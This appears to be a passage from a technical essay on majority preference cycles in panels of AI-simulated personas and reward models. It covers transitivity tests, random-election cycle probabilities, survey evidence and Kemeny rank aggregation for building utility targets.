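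Psychologists call the upper limit the triangle inequality and use it to test whether a person switches between consistent rankings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to people who chose 15 times between each pair in a set of five items. With up to five options, if every triad passes, some mix of consistent rankings fits the shares. Longer lists have to meet further conditions.

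In a fixed panel, if a triad fails the check, some personas must be inconsistent. A triad can also pass when many personas are inconsistent. As the previous section showed, a panel of 100 with 25 inconsistent personas can have a sum of exactly 2. Nor does failing the check mean that a triad is cyclic. If 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 40% prefer C to A, the sum is 2.2, but the majorities still rank A first, B second and C third.

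The check is nearly useless for small fresh panels. With six votes per pair, an apparent cycle passes only if all three votes are 4 to 2. About 27% of the false cycles in the 60% case would pass, compared with 10% of the real ones in a population with the running example's shares, so failing the check is not evidence that a cycle is false.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Pair shares can be used to test stricter conditions than the absence of cycles. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between odours, compares three of these conditions. All three apply when at least half the choices favour x over y and at least half favour y over z.

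- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that at least half favour x over z.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires that the share for x over z is at least the smaller of the other two shares.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that it is at least the larger of the two.

In the running example, 65% prefer the carbon tax to falling poverty and 75% prefer falling poverty to the rate rise, but only 40% prefer the carbon tax to the rate rise, the lowest share the triad sum allows. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that last share to be at least 50%, moderate requires 65% and strong requires 75%.

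Only the weak condition concerns majority cycles. Song and colleagues point out that it holds exactly when some utility function reproduces all the majorities. Single models violated the strong condition in the study by Chawla and colleagues. That condition holds if each option has a score and the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores.

A respondent's preferences can fall well short of strong transitivity without being close to a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits the strength of each preference into a part that follows from one score per option and a part that runs in a circle. If three options have scores α apart and the circular part has strength β, the preferences between neighbours have strength α + β and the preference for the first option over the last has strength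 2α − β. Strong transitivity fails once β is more than half of α, but a cycle appears only when β is more than twice α, a threshold four times as high.

### Seven models and a single noisy ordering

This gap is important for reading the results of Chawla and colleagues. Their four tasks asked which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. Each of the seven models judged all 1,225 pairs in every task. They then tested whether one ordering with random errors could explain the answers:

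1. Sort the items by their average share of wins against all the others.
2. For each triple x, y, z in that order, record how far the share for x over z falls short of the larger of the other two shares, or zero if it doesn't. The test statistic is the average over all triples.
3. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's share from the gap between the two items' average shares. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls when the gap grows and predicts an even split when there is no gap.
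4. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data, and compare their statistics with the real one.

The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and every result was significant at the 5% level for all 28 pairings of model and task. But the median excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

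These results reject a single ordering with one kind of noise, but they don't show how many majority cycles there are. The published table has no column for weak stochastic transitivity, and the test statistic can be zero even when there is a cycle, as it is in the running example. There, the average shares rank falling poverty first, the carbon tax second and the rate rise last, and the 75% for falling poverty over the rate rise is higher than the shares for falling poverty over the carbon tax and for the carbon tax over the rate rise. The results are therefore compatible with the cycle rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues measured in their largest models, although the models and questions were different.

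Chawla and colleagues then fit a mixture of up to five orderings. Each answer is modelled by drawing one ordering at random, according to fixed weights, and then using either a coin toss or a Bradley-Terry model with that ordering's scores. They summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. Human votes on the runaway car split into orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57. The largest group protects children and pregnant women, and the next largest protects doctors and executives.

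| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge properly.

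With a fifth of the pairs held out at a time, the mixture usually predicted the missing answers at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car. On factual questions, the extra orderings look more like confusion than different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one.

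Still, the mixture doesn't explain all the rejections. In eight of the 28 pairings, the effective number of orderings is 1.00, and a single Bradley-Terry ordering always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, with or without coin tosses. One of the eight is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which has the fifth-largest median excess in the study. Either something other than a mixture of orderings caused that result, or the fit failed to find the mixture. The highest effective numbers are also doubtful, because they are close to the maximum of five, and the method became less accurate with five orderings in tests on artificial data.

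### Noise that differs between outcomes

One candidate for the missing explanation is unequal noise. Chawla and colleagues write that all random-utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this requires their assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every item. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each outcome its own variance. With mean utility μ and variance σ², the predicted share for x over y is

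P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model then predicts 92% for x over y, 63% for y over z and only 74% for x over z. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 92% for x over z. The null hypothesis of Chawla and colleagues therefore does not cover this model, and rejecting it does not rule the model out.

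One would expect unequal noise from a panel of personas. They might largely agree about an asteroid impact and disagree widely about a carbon tax, which would give the carbon tax a larger variance. Such a panel could fail the strong condition on many triads and still produce a ranking without cycles, since the formula gives x a majority over y whenever x has the higher mean.

The moderate condition is a better test because a Thurstonian model satisfies it whatever the variances are. The gap in means between x and z is the sum of the gaps from x to y and from y to z, while the square root of the summed variances for x and z is at most the sum of the square roots for the other two pairs. The ratio of gap to square root for x and z therefore can't be lower than both of the other ratios. If a panel breaks the moderate condition more often than votes simulated from a fitted Thurstonian model do,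 then independent noise around one score per outcome does not explain its votes, even if every outcome has its own variance.

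## How many cycles to expect

If personas ranked outcomes at random, almost 9% of triads would be cyclic. In surveys of human voters, the figure is closer to 0.06%. A panel of personas probably falls somewhere in between. Even the lower rate matters for a utility target, because about six of the 9,880 triads among 40 outcomes would be cyclic.

### Random rankings

Voting theorists usually start from the impartial culture assumption, under which every voter picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. Three outcomes have six possible rankings, so three voters can rank them in 6³ = 216 ways. They produce a cycle only if one ranks the outcomes A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, or if they hold the three reverse rankings. The voters can divide either set of rankings among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations are cyclic, a probability of 1/18 (5.6%).

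The chance rises slowly with more voters. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* gives figures that imply 7.5% for seven voters and 8.8% in the limit of a very large electorate. One way to write the limit is

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

The 1/4 would be the chance of a cycle if a coin toss decided each majority. The second term accounts for voters having consistent rankings. Someone who prefers A to B also prefers A to C in two cases out of three, so an outcome that wins one comparison tends to win the other, which makes cycles less likely.

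*Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates* (Kim and Shin, 2026) proves that when rankings are random and the number of voters is odd, adding two voters makes a Condorcet winner less likely. With three outcomes, this means that cycles become more likely as the panel grows. Larger panels removed false cycles in the previous section because the population there had a real preference on each pair, and a larger panel's majority was more likely to match it. With random rankings, the population is evenly split on every pair, so there is no population preference for the majority to match.

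Cycles among random voters are weak. A typical margin among K random voters is about √K, or 10 votes in a panel of 100, whereas the smallest margin in the running example is 20. For all three margins in a cycle to reach 20, at least 80 of the 100 personas would have to hold one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, or at least 80 would have to hold one of their reverses. That would happen in about one random panel in a billion. The 8.8% figure therefore mostly reflects near-ties, and a cycle as clear as the one in the example would have to come from some pattern in the personas' views.

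### Longer lists

The chance of a cycle grows quickly with the number of outcomes. For many voters with random rankings:

| Outcomes | No Condorcet winner | At least one cycle | Average number of cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 26% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 25% | 47% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 49% | at least 72% | 10.5 |

The 72% comes from splitting the ten outcomes into two groups of five. If rankings are random, a persona's order within one group is independent of its order within the other, so the chance that neither group contains a cycle is 0.527², or 28%. Cycles that span both groups can only lower that chance. With 40 outcomes there are eight such groups, and the chance that none contains a cycle is 0.527⁸, or 0.6%. The average number of cyclic triads among 40 outcomes would be 867.

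A cycle among the losing outcomes does no harm in an election, but it still rules out a utility target, which needs a full ranking. As the table shows, a random electorate voting on ten outcomes has a Condorcet winner about half the time but a full ranking at most 28% of the time.

If rankings are random, the chance of having no cycle at all falls faster than the chance of a Condorcet winner as the list of outcomes grows. With three voters, the chance of a winner falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of outcomes, and with larger panels the rate gets closer to 1/n. Doubling the list therefore cuts the chance of a winner by about half at most. The chance of having no cycle falls to its square or lower, because both halves of the doubled list must be free of cycles and the halves are independent, so 10% would become 1% or less. With random rankings, a cycle would be practically certain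 in lists of hundreds of outcomes, such as those Mazeika and colleagues use.

### The theorem of Liu and colleagues

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, turned this into a general result about reward models. A reward model has the same form as a utility target, because it gives each possible response of a language model a score that developers train the language model to maximise. Their first theorem is that, if no pair is tied, scores can match every majority if and only if there is no cycle, as the first section explained for utilities.

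If there are no ties, any cycle of more than three outcomes contains a cyclic triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. So if none of the triads is cyclic, there are no cycles of any length.

For n outcomes and at least three voters with random rankings, the chance of a cycle is at least

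1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on the number of voters. Liu and colleagues then extend the bound to the Luce model, in which outcomes can differ in popularity. Each outcome has a positive weight. A voter draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, draws a second choice from the remaining outcomes in the same way, and continues to the end of the list. The bound still holds if all weights lie within fixed limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of voters.

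This result is weaker than it may seem, because the Luce model has no cycles in the population. If x has weight u and y has weight v, the expected share of voters who prefer x to y is u/(u + v), as in a Bradley-Terry model, so the expected majority favors the outcome with the larger weight. Cycles in a panel arise only from which voters happen to be on it, and for a given list of outcomes with unequal weights, a large enough panel would almost certainly have none. In the theorem, the panel stays the same size while the list grows, so more outcomes fall within the same range of weights until many are nearly tied.

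The limits on the weights in the Luce model also exclude a large bloc of voters with identical rankings, because the chance that two voters share a full ranking shrinks towards zero as the list of outcomes grows. If 51% of a panel agreed on the order of all 500 outcomes, there would be no cycle, and adding outcomes wouldn't create one as long as they kept agreeing.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained with a reward model will fail to represent human preferences effectively, but they prove only that scores can't match every majority. Matching every majority is a very strict standard. If 40 outcomes contain exactly one cyclic triad, some ranking still agrees with 779 of the 780 majorities, and that ranking would be an excellent utility target for most purposes.

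In one simulation, the population itself could have a cycle. The shares of the six rankings of three outcomes were drawn at random, with every division of the population equally likely, and about 6% of the divisions were cyclic. A larger panel would only confirm such a cycle. But the 6% figure depends entirely on the assumption that every division is equally likely, and there is little reason to believe that.

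### What makes cycles rare

A cycle needs a particular kind of disagreement. Define the lead of a ranking as the number of personas who hold it minus the number who hold its exact reverse. If all personas are consistent,

margin of A over B + margin of B over C = 2 × lead of A-B-C

A persona who ranks the outcomes A, B, C adds one vote to both A's margin over B and B's margin over C, and one with the reverse ranking subtracts one from both. Every other ranking adds a vote to one margin and subtracts a vote from the other, so their sum doesn't change. The same holds for the other two pairs of margins in the cycle. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A exactly when each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B has a lead over its reverse that is smaller than the other two leads combined. All three leads must then be positive. In the running example, they are 40, 35 and 25.

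Single-peaked preferences, which follow one common scale as in Black's theorem, prevent cycles. If B is in the middle of the scale, no persona ranks it last, so none holds C-A-B or A-C-B. One of the two possible cycles requires C-A-B to be more common than its reverse, B-A-C, and the other requires A-C-B to be more common than its reverse, B-C-A, so neither can occur. Some personas can depart from the scale and rank B last without creating a cycle, as long as neither C-A-B nor A-C-B is more common than its reverse.

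Even a bloc smaller than a majority can make cycles rare if its members share a ranking and the other personas disagree without any pattern, because the others' votes largely cancel out. Suppose that 20 of 101 personas rank the outcomes A, B, C and the other 81 rank them at random. The chance of a cycle is then about 1% by a normal approximation, compared with almost 9% without the bloc.

Cycles are harder to predict when voters care about several unrelated things. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that with more than one dimension, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only under a very special symmetry in what people want. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without this symmetry, a cycle can run through the whole set of options. Outcomes such as a carbon tax, falling poverty and higher interest rates have no obvious common scale, so on theory alone one might expect many cycles among them.

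### Cycles in human elections

Election data suggest the opposite. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international research programme, had asked voters after each election to rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. About 1,730 people answered per election. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with equal ratings as ties and unrated parties in last place, and then checked which option in each pair the majority preferred.

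A cycle prevented there being a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters, and Alejandro Toledo then beat every rival in 96.7% of resampled electorates. Four other elections had a cycle below the Condorcet winner. In total, five of 8,099 triads (0.06%) were cyclic, compared with about 710 expected from random rankings.

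The results are also stable. Barbaro and Kurella resampled the respondents of each election 10,000 times, and in 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections no resample contained a cycle at the top. Even very close votes rarely led to one. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327 among 938 respondents, and the VVD beat GreenLeft by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle if D66 still beat GreenLeft. But only respondents who ranked GreenLeft above the VVD and the VVD above D66 help to reverse both, and there were just 50 of them.

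Voters did not need to agree on a single scale to avoid cycles. Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties further from them on the left-right scale, but in most elections it took two or three dimensions to explain the ratings. In the Dutch case, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties, and fewer than 20% ranked D66 last. This rough agreement that D66 was in the middle was enough to prevent a cycle.

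Earlier reviews were less certain about how much the paradox matters in practice. Adrian Van Deemen concluded in 2014 that the question was far from settled, mostly for lack of reliable data, according to Barbaro and Kurella. Barbaro and Kurella know of only two national elections in the earlier literature with a likely cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. A 2025 study of 196 parliamentary elections by Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis found that every election had a party that no other party beat. Most had no party that strictly beat all the others, which seems at odds with so few known cycles, but ties or results too close to call may explain much of the difference.

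It is less clear how well these findings carry over to outcomes, because parties compete on a few familiar issues, whereas a list of outcomes can range from interest rates to asteroid impacts. Legislatures may be a better comparison, since they vote on policies, and political scientists have reported cycles there. William Riker argued that amendments to an agricultural spending bill formed a cycle in the US House of Representatives in 1953, and others have described cases in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. These are individual cases that someone chose to write about, so we can't use them to estimate how often cycles occur.

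The ratings also guarantee that each respondent's preferences are consistent, since numbers can't form a cycle. Personas that vote on pairs can be inconsistent, and the 0.06% leaves out any cycles that result.

### Single models, judges and voting personas

Mazeika and colleagues found their cycle rate of below 1% in single models without a persona. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found intransitive preferences in single language models that compared other models' answers, which were texts of varying quality. Neither result measures how often the combined votes of individually consistent personas would form a cycle.

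*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) describes a much larger experiment with personas. It used language models to emulate more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, with data from US national elections and from a participatory budgeting campaign in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents voted on local projects. Each persona had the recorded traits of a real voter, such as age, education and political views. The study reports a transitivity of 97.1% for humans and 74.3% for GPT-4o mini. These figures are not counts of cycles, so they do not show that a quarter of the personas' preferences were cyclic.

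These percentages compare ballots in different formats. A voter could pick one project, approve several, score them from 1 to 5, or divide ten points among them. Majumdar and colleagues looked at pairs of projects and measured how closely a voter's choices on one kind of ballot matched those on another. If a persona gives a playground its highest score but doesn't approve it, the percentage falls, even though neither ballot contains a cycle. A panel could have a figure of 74.3% and no majority cycles, or 100% and many cycles.

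The study still suggests that personas are poor stand-ins for individual people when there are many options. In the American elections, where voters chose between two sides, the personas matched the humans they represented 84.5% of the time on average. In Aarau, the match rate was 28% for a hypothetical vote and under 6% for the real one. Whether a panel has a cycle depends on how many personas hold each full ranking, so a panel could pick the right overall winner but have quite different rankings, and therefore different cycles, from the people it represents.

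### Are personas too alike to cycle?

Personas might produce fewer cycles than people simply because they agree more. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked 640 Korean personas to choose between two positions on eight policy questions and compared the answers with two national surveys of roughly 3,000 people each. Every persona had a sex, age group, education level and region, along with a longer description of the person. With GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, the shares for the first position were:

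| First position | Personas | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before growth | 90% | 68% |
| Stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 97% | 70% |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 12% | 51% |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 79% | 58% |
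| Tax benefits before cash support | 11% | 56% |
| Easier home loans before housing quotas for families | 98% | 53% |

The personas' majorities average 87%, compared with 59% in the surveys. If every persona is consistent, the three majorities in a cycle can add up to at most 200%, so two majorities of 75% or more rule out a cycle. The three smallest persona majorities in the table add up to 224%, while even the three largest in the surveys add up to only 199%. The eight questions are about different subjects and don't form triads, so these sums don't directly test for cycles. But if persona votes on outcomes are similarly lopsided, most triads can't be cyclic.

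Individual personas also gave more similar answers than real people did. When Jang and colleagues used the surveys' original lists of options and asked for a first and second choice, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time. Two real respondents with the same four traits did so 4% to 8% of the time. On housing, 98.8% of the personas put housing built specially for families among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of the people surveyed. All six models in the study differed from the survey results, with average gaps of 23 to 31 percentage points.

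Stereotyping can either prevent cycles or cause them. If every Democratic persona holds one ranking and every Republican persona holds another, there can't be a cycle, because the larger party wins every vote on which they differ. The simulated citizen assembly has only these two parties, so strong party stereotypes would make cycles rarer there. With three stereotypes, none held by a majority, as in the running example, a cycle is possible and its margins can be large. Real people within each bloc would disagree with one another, which usually makes the margins smaller.

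The blocs may not correspond to anything in the population. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between demographic groups on the same eight questions. The personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties. For instance, older personas were the least likely to want stronger environmental penalties, whereas in the survey the oldest group was more in favour than the youngest. A cycle among personas is therefore weak evidence of a cycle among people, and the absence of one is equally weak evidence that people have none.

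The results also depend on which model plays the personas. In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from the records of people surveyed about two unfinished nuclear reactors. Of the real deliberative panel members who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction. The share among the personas ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models, and with three of the models the majority of personas wanted to stop. Since changing the model can reverse a majority on a single question, it could also create or remove a cycle. A cycle rate measured with one model may therefore not hold for another.

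If all personas answered exactly alike, the panel would have the preferences of a single respondent, including any cycles. The panel's cycle rate would then equal the single-model rate of up to 1%, and the margins would be very large because every persona would make the same inconsistent choices. Identical personas therefore rule out cycles caused by disagreement but not cycles caused by a shared inconsistency, which the consistency check for each persona would catch.

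### A rough expectation

None of the studies above counted majority cycles among personas who vote on outcomes, so any estimate has to draw on other settings. For a fixed panel of about 100 consistent personas and outcomes on mixed subjects, it seems a reasonable guess that between 0.1% and 1% of triads would be cyclic. Human elections suggest a rate at or below the bottom of this range, but the rate for outcomes may be higher because they have less of a common scale than parties. It should still be far below the 8.8% for random rankings, given the lopsided votes that Jang and colleagues found. Without a consistency check, the rate could be higher because it would include cycles that come from individual personas' inconsistent preferences.

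For 40 outcomes, this comes to between 10 and 100 cyclic triads. They would probably be spread unevenly, because a single close vote between two outcomes can make many triads cyclic at once. Some lists of 40 might have none. With 373 outcomes, even the election rate of 0.06% would mean about 5,300 cyclic triads, so a list that long with none would be surprising.

Most of these cycles should involve outcomes of similar popularity on unrelated subjects, where the votes are close and the personas' preferences don't follow a common scale. Cycles are less likely at the top of the list, because a panel this uniform will often have a clear favourite. Any three outcomes picked in advance, such as the carbon tax, falling poverty and the rate rise, would most likely not form a cycle, and a cycle with margins of 20 to 50 votes out of 100 would be unusual.

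## Resolving cycles with Kemeny's rule

If the majorities form a cycle, every ranking overrules at least one of them. Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the ranking that agrees with as many individual votes as possible. The score of a ranking r is

K(r) = Σ n(x, y), summed over all pairs in which r places x above y

where n(x, y) is the number of personas who prefer x to y. The ranking with the highest score wins. The panel of 100 casts 300 votes on its three pairs, and the six possible rankings score as follows:

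| Ranking | Votes on A and B | Votes on B and C | Votes on C and A | Score | Margins overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B, C** | 65 | 75 | 40 | **180** | **20** |
| B, C, A | 35 | 75 | 60 | 170 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 65 | 25 | 60 | 150 | 50 |
| B, A, C | 35 | 75 | 40 | 150 | 50 |
| A, C, B | 65 | 25 | 40 | 130 | 70 |
| C, B, A | 35 | 25 | 60 | 120 | 80 |

So the carbon tax comes first, falling poverty second and the rate rise last. This ranking goes against the weakest majority, which preferred the rate rise to the carbon tax by 60 to 40.

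The last column gives a second way to define the rule. Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that the number of votes a ranking goes against equals a fixed number plus the margins it overturns. Here the fixed number is the 35 + 25 + 40 = 100 votes on the losing sides of the three pairs. The ranking A, B, C overturns a margin of 20, so it goes against 120 votes. Kemeny's rule therefore picks the ranking that overturns the smallest total margin, and the third section used that total as a measure of cyclicity. Without cycles or ties, the total is zero and the rule returns the majority ranking.

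The winning ranking is also the one held by the largest group of personas. It agrees with those 40 personas on all three pairs, and with each of the other 60 on only one. With these three groups, the largest group's ranking always wins, so a modest change in group sizes can change the result. Redrawing the panel at random from its own members, as in the third section, nearly always preserves the cycle, but A, B, C wins only about 70% of the time.

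### The most likely true order

The best-known argument for the rule is statistical. Suppose that the outcomes have a true order and that every vote is right with the same probability p, independently of all the others. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, a 2012 paper with that title, attributes this model to Condorcet, who assumed that p is above one half. If r is the true order, the probability of the panel's 300 votes is

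p^K(r) × (1 − p)^(300 − K(r))

Since p is larger than 1 − p, the likelihood is highest for the ranking with the highest score, whatever the exact value of p. Condorcet himself proposed a way to break cycles, but H. Peyton Young showed almost two centuries later that the likelihood argument leads to Kemeny's rule for any number of options, according to *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021).

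In the example, A, B, C agrees with ten more votes than B, C, A, which makes it (p/(1 − p))¹⁰ times as likely. The best estimate of p is 180/300, or 60%, which gives a ratio of about 58. If all six rankings were equally plausible before the vote, A, B, C now has a 98% chance of being the true order.

The most likely order does not always start with the outcome most likely to be best. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) reports Young's finding that when votes are noisy enough, the option most likely to be best is the winner of the Borda count, which ranks outcomes by their total votes over all pairs. Falling poverty has 110 votes, the carbon tax 105 and the rate rise 85. But falling poverty is the most likely to be best only if p is below about 50.5%, when votes are hardly more accurate than coin tosses.

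### When there is no true order

The likelihood argument makes sense if the personas are estimating a fact, such as which of two cities has more people. It is much less convincing when they compare a carbon tax with falling poverty. The 35 personas who rank falling poverty first and the carbon tax last have different preferences from the others, and aren't making a mistake about the correct order.

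The votes in the example also look nothing like errors around one true order. If each vote were independently right with probability 60%, a persona would have cyclic preferences over the triad with probability 0.6 × 0.4, so about 24 of the 100 personas would have them, but none do.

The Mallows model avoids this problem by treating each persona's whole ranking as a noisy copy of the true one, with a probability that falls by the same factor for every reversed pair. Kemeny's rule gives the most likely order under this model too. Fitted to the example with A-B-C as the true order, the model predicts that about 37 personas hold B-A-C or A-C-B, which each reverse one pair, and about 27 hold B-C-A or C-A-B, which each reverse two. The actual numbers are 0 and 60. The 98% is an artefact of modelling the panel as one camp when it consists of three.

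The true order could instead be the majority ranking of the population from which the profiles come. The panel is then a noisy sample, and votes that differ from the population's majority are sampling error. This makes sense if the population has a majority ranking, but if the population has a cycle, there is again no true order to recover.

A different argument for the rule doesn't assume a true order. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only one with a certain set of properties. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) lists them as majority, neutrality, consistency and the Condorcet winner property. Neutrality means that the names of the outcomes don't matter. Consistency means that if two panels separately arrive at the same ranking, the combined panel does too. Kemeny's rule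 is consistent because the two panels' scores add up.

When personas have different values, the Kemeny ranking seems better defended as a compromise that overrules as few votes as possible. That is a reasonable aim, although the rule counts every vote equally, however little the persona cares about the pair.

### Why long lists are hard

Forty outcomes have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ rankings, too many to score one by one. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of outcomes, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The task is equivalent to drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of every pair, then finding the set of arrows with the smallest total margin of victory whose reversal leaves no cycle. This is the feedback arc set problem, a standard problem about networks. Reversing one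 arrow can break many cycles at once, so treating each cycle separately may miss the best set.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with three voters. Peters proved this in July 2026, settling a question that had been open for 25 years, and credits the language model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra with finding the construction behind the proof. Madarasi (2026) proved the same result independently in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. He also showed that the boundary between easy and hard cases lies at majorities of two thirds. If every majority is larger than that, there can be no cycle and the majority ranking is the only Kemeny ranking. If majorities of two thirds or less are allowed, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters that is three or more. Checking that a given ranking is optimal is also hard in general.

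These results concern the worst case. Jang and colleagues found lopsided majorities, which suggests that Kemeny's rule will usually be much easier to apply to a panel of personas.

### How to compute the ranking anyway

The first step is to split the outcomes into groups linked by cycles, as in the third section. If there are no tied pairs, a higher group belongs ahead of a lower one, because that order overturns no majority between them. Each group can then be ranked separately. Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026) note in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* that this group order holds in every optimal ranking and for arbitrary pair weights, so it also applies to votes from fresh panels.

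Splitting does not always help, since a single close vote can put the whole list in one group. Another option is then to look for pairs whose order is the same in every Kemeny ranking. Under a known rule, if at least three quarters of the votes fall on one side in each of an outcome's comparisons, its order relative to every other outcome follows the majority. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) lowers the threshold slightly, to 72.5% in some cases.

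*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) gives a test that can settle the order of individual pairs. Suppose x beats y, but a ranking places y above x with some other outcomes between them. Moving x to just above y, or y to just below x, would correct their order. Either move gains the margin of x over y but may overturn other majorities. If that margin exceeds a weighted average of the largest losses the two moves could cause, at least one move improves the ranking, so no Kemeny ranking places y above x. Each settled pair leaves fewer outcomes that could stand between other pairs, so repeating the test can settle more.

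For groups of up to about 20 outcomes, dynamic programming then gives an exact answer. It builds the ranking from the top and stores the best order for every set of outcomes in the top places. Twenty outcomes take about 20 × 2²⁰, or 21 million, steps.

Larger groups call for an integer program, in which a variable z(x, y) is 1 if x is above y and 0 if it is below. The program maximises Σ n(x, y) × z(x, y), subject to two conditions:

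1. z(x, y) + z(y, x) = 1 for every pair.
2. z(x, y) + z(y, w) + z(w, x) ≤ 2 for every triad, in both directions.

The second condition, the triangle constraint, is the upper limit of the triad sum check applied to a single ranking. It rules out cyclic triads and therefore, as the previous section showed, longer cycles too. Forty outcomes give 19,760 triangle constraints, which is a small problem for modern software, but 373 outcomes give about 17 million. Solvers usually start without most of the constraints and add only those that a trial solution violates. Phung and Hamel combine the integer program with their test and a form of splitting, and say the approach is suitable for up to a thousand candidates.

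### Approximations and a fast special case

If finding the exact Kemeny ranking takes too long, some quicker methods limit how many more votes their ranking can go against. Phung and Hamel's 2026 paper lists several. The ranking with the smallest total difference in positions from the voters' rankings goes against at most twice as many votes as the Kemeny ranking. Copeland's rule, which ranks outcomes by their number of majority wins, goes against at most four times as many, or nine times as many if the pair shares need not come from one set of consistent rankings, as with fresh panels.

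These guarantees are little help when the votes are close. In the example, the Kemeny ranking goes against 120 votes and the worst of the six rankings goes against 180, which is only 1.5 times as many, so all six satisfy a factor-of-two guarantee. A better practical check is to run the integer program for a limited time. Solvers report the best ranking found so far and an upper bound on the best possible score. The difference between that bound and the ranking's score is the most that could still be gained.

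In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) found a special case that has cycles but is still easy to solve. They score a ranking by multiplying its pair shares instead of adding them. The ranking A, B, C scores 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.195, and B, C, A scores 0.158. Taking logarithms turns this into a Kemeny problem in which each pair's weight is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the pair share.

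The CloseSort algorithm represents each outcome by an arrow in a plane. It requires the log-odds of every pair to equal the signed area spanned by the pair's two arrows. When this holds, adding one extra arrow so that they all sum to zero, then sorting them by direction, gives the best ranking even when there are cycles.

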